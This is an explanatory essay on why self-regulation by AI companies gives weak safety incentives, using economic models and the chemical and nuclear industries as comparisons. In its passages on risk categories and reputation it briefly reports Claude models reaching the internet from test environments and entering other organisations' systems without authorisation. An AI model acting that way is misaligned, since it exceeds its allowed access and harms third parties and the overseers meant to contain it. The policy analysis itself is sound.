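# Why self-regulation by technology companies gives weak incentives for managing AI risk, and what standards would need to do instead

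## What are self-regulation and standards?

Under self-regulation, companies write the rules for their own conduct, alone or as an industry, and judge whether they have followed them. Under government regulation, a public authority sets the rules and can punish anyone who breaks them. Most industries have a mixture of the two, often with a government agency that could step in. Artificial intelligence in the United States is mostly self-regulated. In September 2026, the leaders of six AI companies signed a safety accord with President Donald Trump, who told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

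Most of those six are frontier AI companies, meaning they develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Critics argue that self-regulation rewards such a company more for looking safe than for being safe. Defenders think the companies are better placed to manage the risks than any legislature. Both camps use words like "commitment", "standard" and "audit" loosely, and much of the disagreement depends on what those words mean.

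### From a promise to a law

The terms range from statements that bind nobody to rules with penalties. Toward the binding end, outsiders do more to write the rules, check compliance and punish violations.

A company's statement about itself is a weak form of self-regulation. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Outsiders cannot tell from this phrase when OpenAI has met the condition.

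A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law requires it to make or keep. Companies often make such promises jointly and to a government, which makes breaking them more embarrassing. The best-known set, the White House's 2023 *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, lists eight commitments, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publishing reports on significant new models. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the promises to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien doubted at the time how much force the promises would have without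 legislation behind them. They also noted that companies promised to test their models but did not say what effect bad results would have on the decision to release one.

A safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, partly fills that gap. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. This is much more definite than a promise to test. But the company still chooses the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed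 them.

A standard is an agreed written specification of what a product or process must achieve, which somebody can use to check it. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a legal article in favour of governing AI through private standards, distinguishes standards from the many lists of AI principles published over the past decade. Words like "fairness" and "accountability" give a developer little guidance on how to build anything. Technical standards cover matters such as data formats and test procedures, and management standards cover how an organisation assigns responsibility and handles risk. The 2023 commitments mention one management standard for AI, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as something companies might adopt, but do not require it.

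An audit examines whether a company does what a set of rules requires. Conformity assessment is the wider procedure for deciding whether a product or organisation meets a standard. It can include testing, inspection and certification, as BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment* explains, and the assessor may be the company itself (a first party), a customer (a second party) or someone independent of both (a third party). So "assessed against the standard" can mean that the company did the assessment itself. The bodies that write standards do not necessarily check compliance themselves. ISO's *What is conformity assessment?* says that ISO, the international standards organisation, does not carry out certification.

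The six AI companies in the 2026 accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Their deadline for having minimum internal standards in place is a month later. Without an outside standard, an auditor can only check a company against its own rules, so a company with undemanding rules will pass.

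Regulation proper is at the far end from self-regulation. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The rules on general-purpose models and the Act's chapter on penalties both apply from 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The United States has no federal equivalent, but some states have passed frontier AI safety laws. The lead lawmakers behind three of these laws called recent AI hacking incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

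Both laws and voluntary pledges can contain high-level principles or specific rules. Schuett and colleagues contrast the principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce than principles and leave developers in less doubt, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin by making mostly high-level principles compulsory, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves.

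### Who writes a standard

Standards can be part of self-regulation or of government regulation, because industry can write a standard and a law can require companies to follow it.

Most standards are developed by consensus at standards development organisations. Mueller and Yoo note that some of these are consortia made up mostly of companies, while others also include academics and civil society groups. Occasionally one firm's product becomes the standard because it is so widely used, as happened with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for running AI computations on its chips. Adoption is voluntary in all these cases. A company that helps to write a standard, adopts it and then declares itself compliant is still regulating itself.

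A standard can gain legal weight without any change to its text. In workplace safety law, for example, a code of practice is not itself the law, but an inspector can cite one when ordering an employer to fix a hazard, and a court can use it to decide what precautions were reasonable. A legislature could give an industry-drafted AI standard a similar role.

The signatories of the 2026 accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) describes the accord as charting a path toward "a self-regulation standard" and welcomes it as in many ways a positive step. The phrase accurately describes a specification that companies write and apply to themselves.

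### What counts as AI risk

AI risk here covers four kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system's help. The 2023 commitments specifically mention biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Accidents are harms that nobody intended, such as those caused by an error in a system that a hospital or bank relies on. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits people set for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Harm to users includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and harm to children who talk to chatbots.

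The categories overlap. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. One could class these as accidents or as an early, limited form of loss of control.

To compare such different harms, risk managers look at how likely each one is and how bad it would be. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the German regulator's explanation, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, adds the practical consequence: the higher the risk, the stricter the rules. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

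risk = probability × severity

Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing $1 million of damage. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage, or $100,000 a year. A fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage has the same expected loss. If a system has several possible faults, their expected losses are added together. A company can lower the total by making harm less likely, such as with a model that refuses dangerous requests, or by limiting the damage, such as with a quick way to shut the model down.

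Many people would accept the frequent $1 million fault but refuse the rare $1 billion one, even though multiplying probability by severity gives the same result for both. A risk tolerance, the greatest risk that a company or society will accept, therefore has to state the probability and the severity separately. This is harder for frontier AI because nobody knows either number well. Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on the assumption that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast.

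### The argument and the opposing case

The argument against relying on self-regulation is that companies respond to what outsiders can see, since customers, investors and legislators can reward or punish only what they notice. Outsiders can see promises more easily than risk. Anyone can read a safety framework, but few people can measure the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon, and even the developer may not know it. On this argument, without outside rules, companies direct effort toward promises because the next dollar earns more when spent on reassurance than on reducing risk. This can hold even if executives are honest and companies do some safety work. Schuett and colleagues likewise assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'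 safety commitments*, says the public bears the costs of unsafe decisions by AI developers, and wants legal liability and regulation to change that.

Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies know their systems best and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, which Schuett and colleagues also accept. Companies can also act faster than legislatures. In September 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives said that technological progress had helped to make an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the US vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Mueller and Yoo admit that private standards are not binding and that industry can capture them, but they insist on comparing these standards with governments as they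 are, not with an ideal regulator. Companies also face pressure from customers, who can leave, which is why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that "safety is how trust is earned". Staff can object or talk to newspapers, and courts can award damages. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

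The arguments for and against self-regulation are largely compatible, since a company can understand its models better than anyone and still prefer that others not share that understanding. The two sides disagree mainly over whether customers, staff and courts respond to the actual risk or only to the perceived risk, and whether they respond in time. Employees are probably best placed to see the risk, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Courts usually act after the harm has happened. They also apply laws that the companies did not write, so citing the fear of lawsuits as an incentive is already partly an argument for outside rules.

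### The main promises, 2023 to 2026

- **21 July 2023, White House.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) brought in eight more that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) added Apple in July 2024.
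- **21 May 2024, Seoul.** Sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- **4 August 2026, White House.** Leading AI companies met officials to discuss a framework for government review of frontier models before launch. There was no plan to publish the details, as SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes the result as a new voluntary framework.
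- **29 September 2026, White House.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It provides for internal controls, internal and external checks on them, and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding"; it creates no legal duty.
- **December 2026, United Kingdom.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that followed a meeting with King Charles III. Whether they bind anyone is unclear, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

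## Why would a company manage its image rather than its risk?

Reassuring the public can be more profitable than reducing risk. Even honest executives can therefore end up managing the company's image rather than its risk, just by approving only projects that pay for themselves.

### A safeguard and a publicity campaign

In a hypothetical example, an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million, a saving of twice the safeguard's cost.

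But the company would bear only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. The safeguard is therefore worth $10 million a year to the company, $40 million less than it costs, so the company declines it. The marketing department then proposes spending $10 million on publicity, perhaps a safety report and a launch conference. This would not change the risk, but it would bring in $30 million of sales (treated here as pure profit, since supplying software to one more customer costs little). The company agrees and ends up $20 million ahead.

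The company is not short of money in this story, and it could afford both. It turns down the safeguard because the safeguard loses money, and it would do so even if nobody had thought of the publicity. If *s* is the share of the harm that the company bears, and *R* is the extra profit from customers who notice the safeguard and value it, the company buys the safeguard when, in millions of dollars:

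100*s* + *R* > 50

The table shows the yearly gain or loss to the company from buying the safeguard, in millions of dollars.

| Share of harm borne | Customers cannot see the safeguard (*R* = 0) | Customers see it and bring $30 million (*R* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −40 | −10 |
| 20% | −30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | +30 |
| 100% | +50 | +80 |

If customers can't see the safeguard, buying it makes sense only if the company bears more than half of the harm. That threshold falls to 20% if customers can see the safeguard and reward it as much as they reward the publicity. A company that bears 10% of the harm still wouldn't buy it, because customers mostly pay for their own safety and most of the harm falls on someone else. Customers who could see the real level of risk would also presumably stop paying for publicity that doesn't change it.

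### Who pays for the accident

The 90% of the harm that the company ignores is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who decide to cause it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people who bought it. They expect the problem to be severe for AI. If a court buys biased software to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer rather than the court. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that nobody could hold one company liable for them. Others may fall on future generations, who can't sue the company or switch to a competitor.

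Companies sometimes make the same point themselves. Askell and her co-authors all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and they cite Microsoft's request for regulation of facial recognition. If no law prevents misuse of the technology and nobody can hold its makers liable, a company that builds in protections pays for them and may gain little from them.

### What buyers cannot see

Markets make many products safe. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research for a general audience, points out that people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. This incentive works if buyers can tell good brakes from bad ones before they buy or soon afterwards.

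Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. The safety of a frontier AI model is largely like this. In the invented example, a company without the safeguard has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and a company with it has about a 95% chance. A customer who watched both for a decade would most likely see no accident at either. Askell and colleagues note that waiting for accidents is also a bad way to learn about irreversible harms.

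The company may not know the risk either. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and nobody can test every input, so a developer can honestly believe that a model is safer than it is. An overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it bears all the harm. Companies probably know their own systems better than anyone else does, but they may still not know them very well, which weakens the common defence of self-regulation based on that knowledge.

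### Effort moves to the task that people can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. The analysis explains why rewarding visible safety work can reduce safety work that isn't visible.

Suppose a worker puts effort *t₁* into a measured task and *t₂* into an unmeasured one. The worker earns *a₁* for each unit of effort on the first and *a₂* on the second, and gets tired according to the total, at a cost *C*. In a simple version of the model, leaving out uncertainty about pay, the worker chooses the two efforts to maximise:

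*a₁t₁* + *a₂t₂* − *C*(*t₁* + *t₂*)

If an hour on the first task pays more than an hour on the second (*a₁* > *a₂*), a worker who finds them equally tiring will spend every hour on the first. An employer who cannot measure the second task cannot pay for it, so *a₂* is zero and any bonus for the first task takes time away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a flat wage can be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure one of the tasks well.

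Opponents of tying teachers' pay to pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drop creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the test. In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher passing pupils the answers. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality.

For an AI company, the measured tasks include publishing a safety framework, signing a pledge and scoring well on a well-known safety test. Searching for a dangerous ability that no outsider has asked about is an unmeasured task. If the same researchers do both, more praise for the measured work may mean they do less of the unmeasured work. An employer could reduce this problem by paying a flat wage, but nobody can do the equivalent for an AI company, because customers, investors and politicians all reward what they happen to notice.

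The theory assumes that the tasks compete for effort, but sometimes they don't. If a safety report forces a company to run tests it would otherwise have skipped, the report improves both the company's image and its knowledge of the risk. Disclosure probably replaces safety work in some cases and encourages it in others, and which effect a given kind of disclosure has is an empirical question.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. No paper dealt mainly with risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or with ways of containing a model that might be working against its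 developer. Commercial incentives are a weaker explanation for the 19 papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because the benefit to the company is less direct. Counting papers also misses unpublished work and is a poor measure of spending. Still, Delaney and colleagues expected several of the neglected topics to stay neglected, because they found little incentive for companies to study them, whether from reputation, regulation or product quality.

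### The race to release

Competition pushes companies to release products quickly. Careful testing can delay a release by months, while a publicity campaign can run without delaying it, so a company in a hurry has more reason to cut testing than publicity.

Askell and colleagues describe the result as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each gains by being less careful than the rest. In an example with two companies, again with invented numbers, each earns $100 million if both test properly and $60 million if both rush, because faulty products put customers off the whole industry. If only one rushes, it earns $150 million and its careful rival earns $20 million. Rushing pays better whatever the other company does ($150 million against $100 million if the rival tests, $60 million against $20 million if it doesn't). So both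 rush, and each earns $60 million instead of the $100 million it would have earned if both had tested.

Different payoffs can change this. Call a company's earnings *a* if both test, *b* if it tests alone, *c* if it rushes alone and *d* if both rush, and let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival testing. It should test when:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

If customers or the law cut a company's earnings from $150 million to $90 million when it rushes and its rival doesn't, testing becomes worthwhile for a company that is more than 80% sure its rival will test too. Companies therefore have a reason to show each other convincing evidence of their precautions. Repeated dealings also help, since a company that cheats this year can expect its rivals to retaliate next year.

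Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't race to the bottom in the same way. Askell and her co-authors think this is most likely because regulation, liability and other pressures already make drug companies pay for much of the harm they cause. They also acknowledge that the whole argument depends on there being an advantage to going first, which may not exist. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. Where that is true of AI, companies have less reason to skip tests.

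### Promises that head off a law

A company may also restrain itself to prevent legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a contest in which consumers must spend time and money to enter politics. Suppose, to simplify, that a law would be worth $20 million to the public and that campaigning for it would cost $5 million. If companies voluntarily provide $16 million of the benefit, the law would add only $4 million, which is less than the campaign would cost.

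This partly supports self-regulation. The public gets $16 million without paying for a campaign, which would have left it with $15 million. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms released less toxic waste as the threat of regulation grew. But the benefit depends on the threat being credible, and on people being able to tell whether companies have delivered. If legislators can't measure the risk from AI models, a promise that merely persuades them the problem is under control will prevent a law as effectively as a real improvement would, and for less money.

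Companies have been fairly open about the motive. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, quotes a report by the software company SAP that recommended a global code of conduct as a "market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation". SAP worried that regulation might hinder the technology, and defenders of private rules share that worry. Hemphill and Longstreet (2023), in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, stress the speed of such rules and their reach across borders, but concede that they lack effective enforcement and so have to rely on incentives. This is a serious weakness if those incentives favour image over safety.

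### Telling only the good news

A company can mislead people without lying to them. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while holding back the bad. In one of their examples, a cruise line advertised its advanced wastewater treatment when only the 3 of its 26 ships that sailed under Alaska's strict laws had it. In another, American electric utilities that joined a voluntary government programme for reporting greenhouse gases reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose. They could do this because the rules let them report only their successful projects. Utilities outside the programme cut their emissions over the same period.

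When a company is silent about a risk, outsiders often don't know whether it is hiding a bad result or never looked for one, so they have less reason to assume the worst. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of a good result on some test, and publishes the result only if it is good. Silence should lower outsiders' estimate of a good result to 67% if they think there is a 50% chance that the company ran the test, and to 29% if they are 90% sure that it did. Silence therefore does less harm to a company's reputation when nobody expects it to have measured anything, which gives an AI company a reason not to look too hard for bad news. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's finding that environmental management systems, which improve what managers know, discourage greenwash by firms with poor prospects.

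More scrutiny has mixed effects. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, activists who attack firms for one-sided disclosure deter greenwash, but some firms, including ones with good records, respond by disclosing less. BP drew more anger for its green advertising than Exxon did for open scepticism about climate change. Similarly, an AI company that publishes an imperfect safety report may be criticised more than a rival that publishes nothing. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) also describes firms that respond to pressure for reports by disclosing their less harmful impacts, which makes them seem open.

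An AI company could manage its image through a product feature rather than a report. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI's 2019 article, a company is racing to sell drone software. The software has a popular feature that explains its decisions, but the company knows that the explanations are misleading and are there "more for reassurance than clarification". Regulators lack the expertise to notice until there is a disaster.

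### When reputation does work

Companies care about their reputations, and an accident is terrible publicity, so they have a real incentive to prevent one. This incentive can be effective when people can see the harm, when it follows soon after the decision that caused it, and when they can trace it to one company. It is much stronger if the victims are customers.

Research on polluters illustrates the last condition. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the market value firms lost after breaking environmental laws with the legal penalties they paid. If customers and business partners had also punished the firms, the loss of value should have been clearly larger than the legal penalties. The two were about the same size, so legal penalties accounted for most of the loss. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady,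 Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* (Jones and Rubin, 2001) also found no significant overall response from investors, and concluded that markets punish firms only for harming their customers or suppliers. Pollution mostly harms neighbours, who can't withdraw their business because they don't trade with the firm.

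These studies cover pollution by firms with publicly traded shares, and a frightening AI accident might alarm customers more than a chemical leak does. But the conditions do help to sort the risks of AI:

- **Offensive or dangerous answers to users.** These meet all the conditions. A user can post a screenshot within minutes, with the company's name on it. Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback makes such embarrassments less likely.
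- **Errors in a hospital or bank.** People may notice these quickly, but the developer and the institution that installed the system can blame each other.
- **Intrusions by AI agents into other organisations' computers.** The evidence is in computer logs, which the victim may not check. The public knows of the four cases at Anthropic because the company disclosed them.
- **Discrimination.** A rejected applicant sees one rejection. The pattern shows up only in statistics, and the applicant is usually not the AI company's customer.
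- **Help with weapons.** There may be nothing to see for years and then an attack, after which investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.
- **Severe loss of control.** This might be visible and traceable, but far too late for customers to react.

Reputation therefore gives companies good reason to prevent frequent, fairly small harms to their own users. It gives them much less reason to prevent rare, severe harms to everyone else, which safety frameworks are supposed to address.

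### Is it all ethics washing?

Some critics dismiss corporate AI ethics as "ethics washing", meaning that companies try to look responsible to the public without acting responsibly. De Laat tested this charge on 24 companies that had publicly committed to principles for responsible AI, by searching for what each had published about putting them into practice. Fourteen had announced no concrete change in how they governed AI, and half had produced no training materials or software tools.

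Google, Microsoft and IBM had done far more. They had released free software for detecting bias, explaining a model's predictions and protecting models or their data, and they had proposed standard ways of documenting models and the data behind them. De Laat concludes that it is wrong to accuse these three of mere ethics washing. Their efforts don't seem to have delayed regulation, since all three publicly accepted from mid-2018 that it was coming. De Laat also rejects the complaint that technical tools distract from ethical debate, because a tool that offers several definitions of fairness gives people something specific to debate.

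This is a fair correction to the cruder version of the argument. But outsiders can download and inspect free software, so a company can improve its image by making the software good. De Laat could not inspect decisions inside the companies in the same way. The study relies on what they published about themselves, and de Laat says it cannot show whether an ethics board ever changed or stopped a project. None of the three companies had set up a permanent outside advisory group. Google dropped a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon only after the details became public and its employees protested. The study also predates ChatGPT and leaves out OpenAI, which had only just begun selling products.

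Interviews give a partial view of what happens inside companies. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed twelve people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them practitioners at AI companies, about involving the public in AI development. Some worried about how it would look to publicise such work, or not to, and Groves and colleagues saw this as a reason for companies to avoid experimenting with it. Others saw no incentive to publish what they had learned, because rivals might use it. One feared that such projects would become a "marketing veneer of responsible AI", and recalled being told to go back to the participants and get a different answer.

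The same person said that five years of bad headlines about the technology industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue". This is somewhat at odds with the idea that companies are obsessed with their image. Perhaps staff worry about publicity more than investors do, or companies gain more from good publicity than they lose from bad. Twelve interviews on one fairly specialised topic aren't enough to settle the question.

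The interviews also include people who sincerely wanted to do good and were frustrated that they had to justify their work in terms of revenue. Askell and her co-authors don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it in order to examine something like a worst case. They warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. Conscience can shift an AI company's decisions at the margin, but it is hard to know how much of a $40 million shortfall a company would accept for reasons of conscience, year after year, when its competitors are less scrupulous.

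### Wouldn't a catastrophe ruin the company too?

Frontier AI companies have a great deal to lose. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and a serious accident would put it out of business. Cutting the yearly chance of that accident by half a percentage point would be worth $1 billion a year to its owners, so they would readily buy the $50 million safeguard. Assuming that the company bears only 10% of the harm from a $20 billion accident would greatly understate its loss.

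But a company can't lose more than it has, so, as Askell and colleagues note, it is likely to give too little weight to the most extreme risks. A company worth $2 billion that causes $20 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, which is one way to arrive at the 10% in the example. The $200 billion company has the same problem with a larger disaster. If the accident would do $20 trillion of damage, cutting its chance by half a percentage point is worth $100 billion a year to society but still only $1 billion to the owners. They would refuse a safeguard that cost $2 billion a year, and they might well refuse to delay an important release.

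The cap also removes the financial reason to make a catastrophic accident less severe. Once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, its owners lose the same amount whether the total is $300 billion or $20 trillion, so a precaution that could only reduce the damage from $20 trillion to $300 billion would save them no money. Insurance may not help, because some losses would be too large for any insurer to cover, and in the worst cases there might be no working court to award damages.

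Executives have reason to fear a catastrophe whatever it would do to the company's finances, because it could harm them and their families. How far this fear changes what they do depends partly on their competitors. A chief executive who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month gains little personal safety by holding back.

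## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Nuclear power operators, chemical companies and social media platforms have all tried to regulate themselves after losing the public's trust. The nuclear industry's programme is the usual example of success. The chemical industry's programme didn't reduce its members' pollution, although it may have prevented accidents. The platforms mostly reported on their own conduct until the European Union linked their code to a law.

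### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. People didn't distinguish one company from another unless they lived near a plant. In 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt.

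*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with over 100 management practices and no required results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't say by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member of the industry's trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

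To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used a federal database to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

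The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme turned public attention to the firms outside it.

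Companies chose whether to join, which makes this comparison hard to interpret. If those that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For instance, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join without directly changing emissions at its Louisiana plant. Any difference between the Louisiana plant and similar plants owned by other firms is then more likely to be an effect of membership. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

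A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of typical reductions. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no reduction on average. Under some assumptions, it found that membership raised air pollution relative to plant size by 7–9%. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found a reduction.

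*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership in the same programme prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Another statistical method gave a much smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would save $180 million a year. This is good evidence for self-regulation. The programme probably reduced accidents but not pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

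Critics usually proposed outside checks, and the industry adopted them. In 2002 the industry replied to its critics that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005 every member had to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

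Certification may have failed because the certifiers checked only procedures, and a company can have all the right procedures and still pollute. Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found. The six AI companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors could repeat the chemical industry's experience if their auditors check only that procedures exist.

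### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. By December the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it, and its board consists mainly of their chief executives.

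The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered INPO as a model for oil companies. By the Commission's account, INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where they also assessed how staff performed in a simulator. INPO discouraged box-ticking, and its inspectors didn't write their reports as checklists.

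INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 10–15% of sites got a 3 or a 4, and a chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO can also cost a member money. By its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO sends its evaluations to the operators' collective insurer, and they affect members' premiums. If a member won't fix a serious problem, INPO goes to the member's chief executive, then to the member's board, and may finally suspend its membership. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

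INPO's oversight is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. If INPO learns that a member has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

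American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO reports that workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are now near their lowest ever. It also reports that emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and that the industry is finding it hard to halve the number of serious events, as it had planned. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed history of the change, credits self-regulation with a surprising success.

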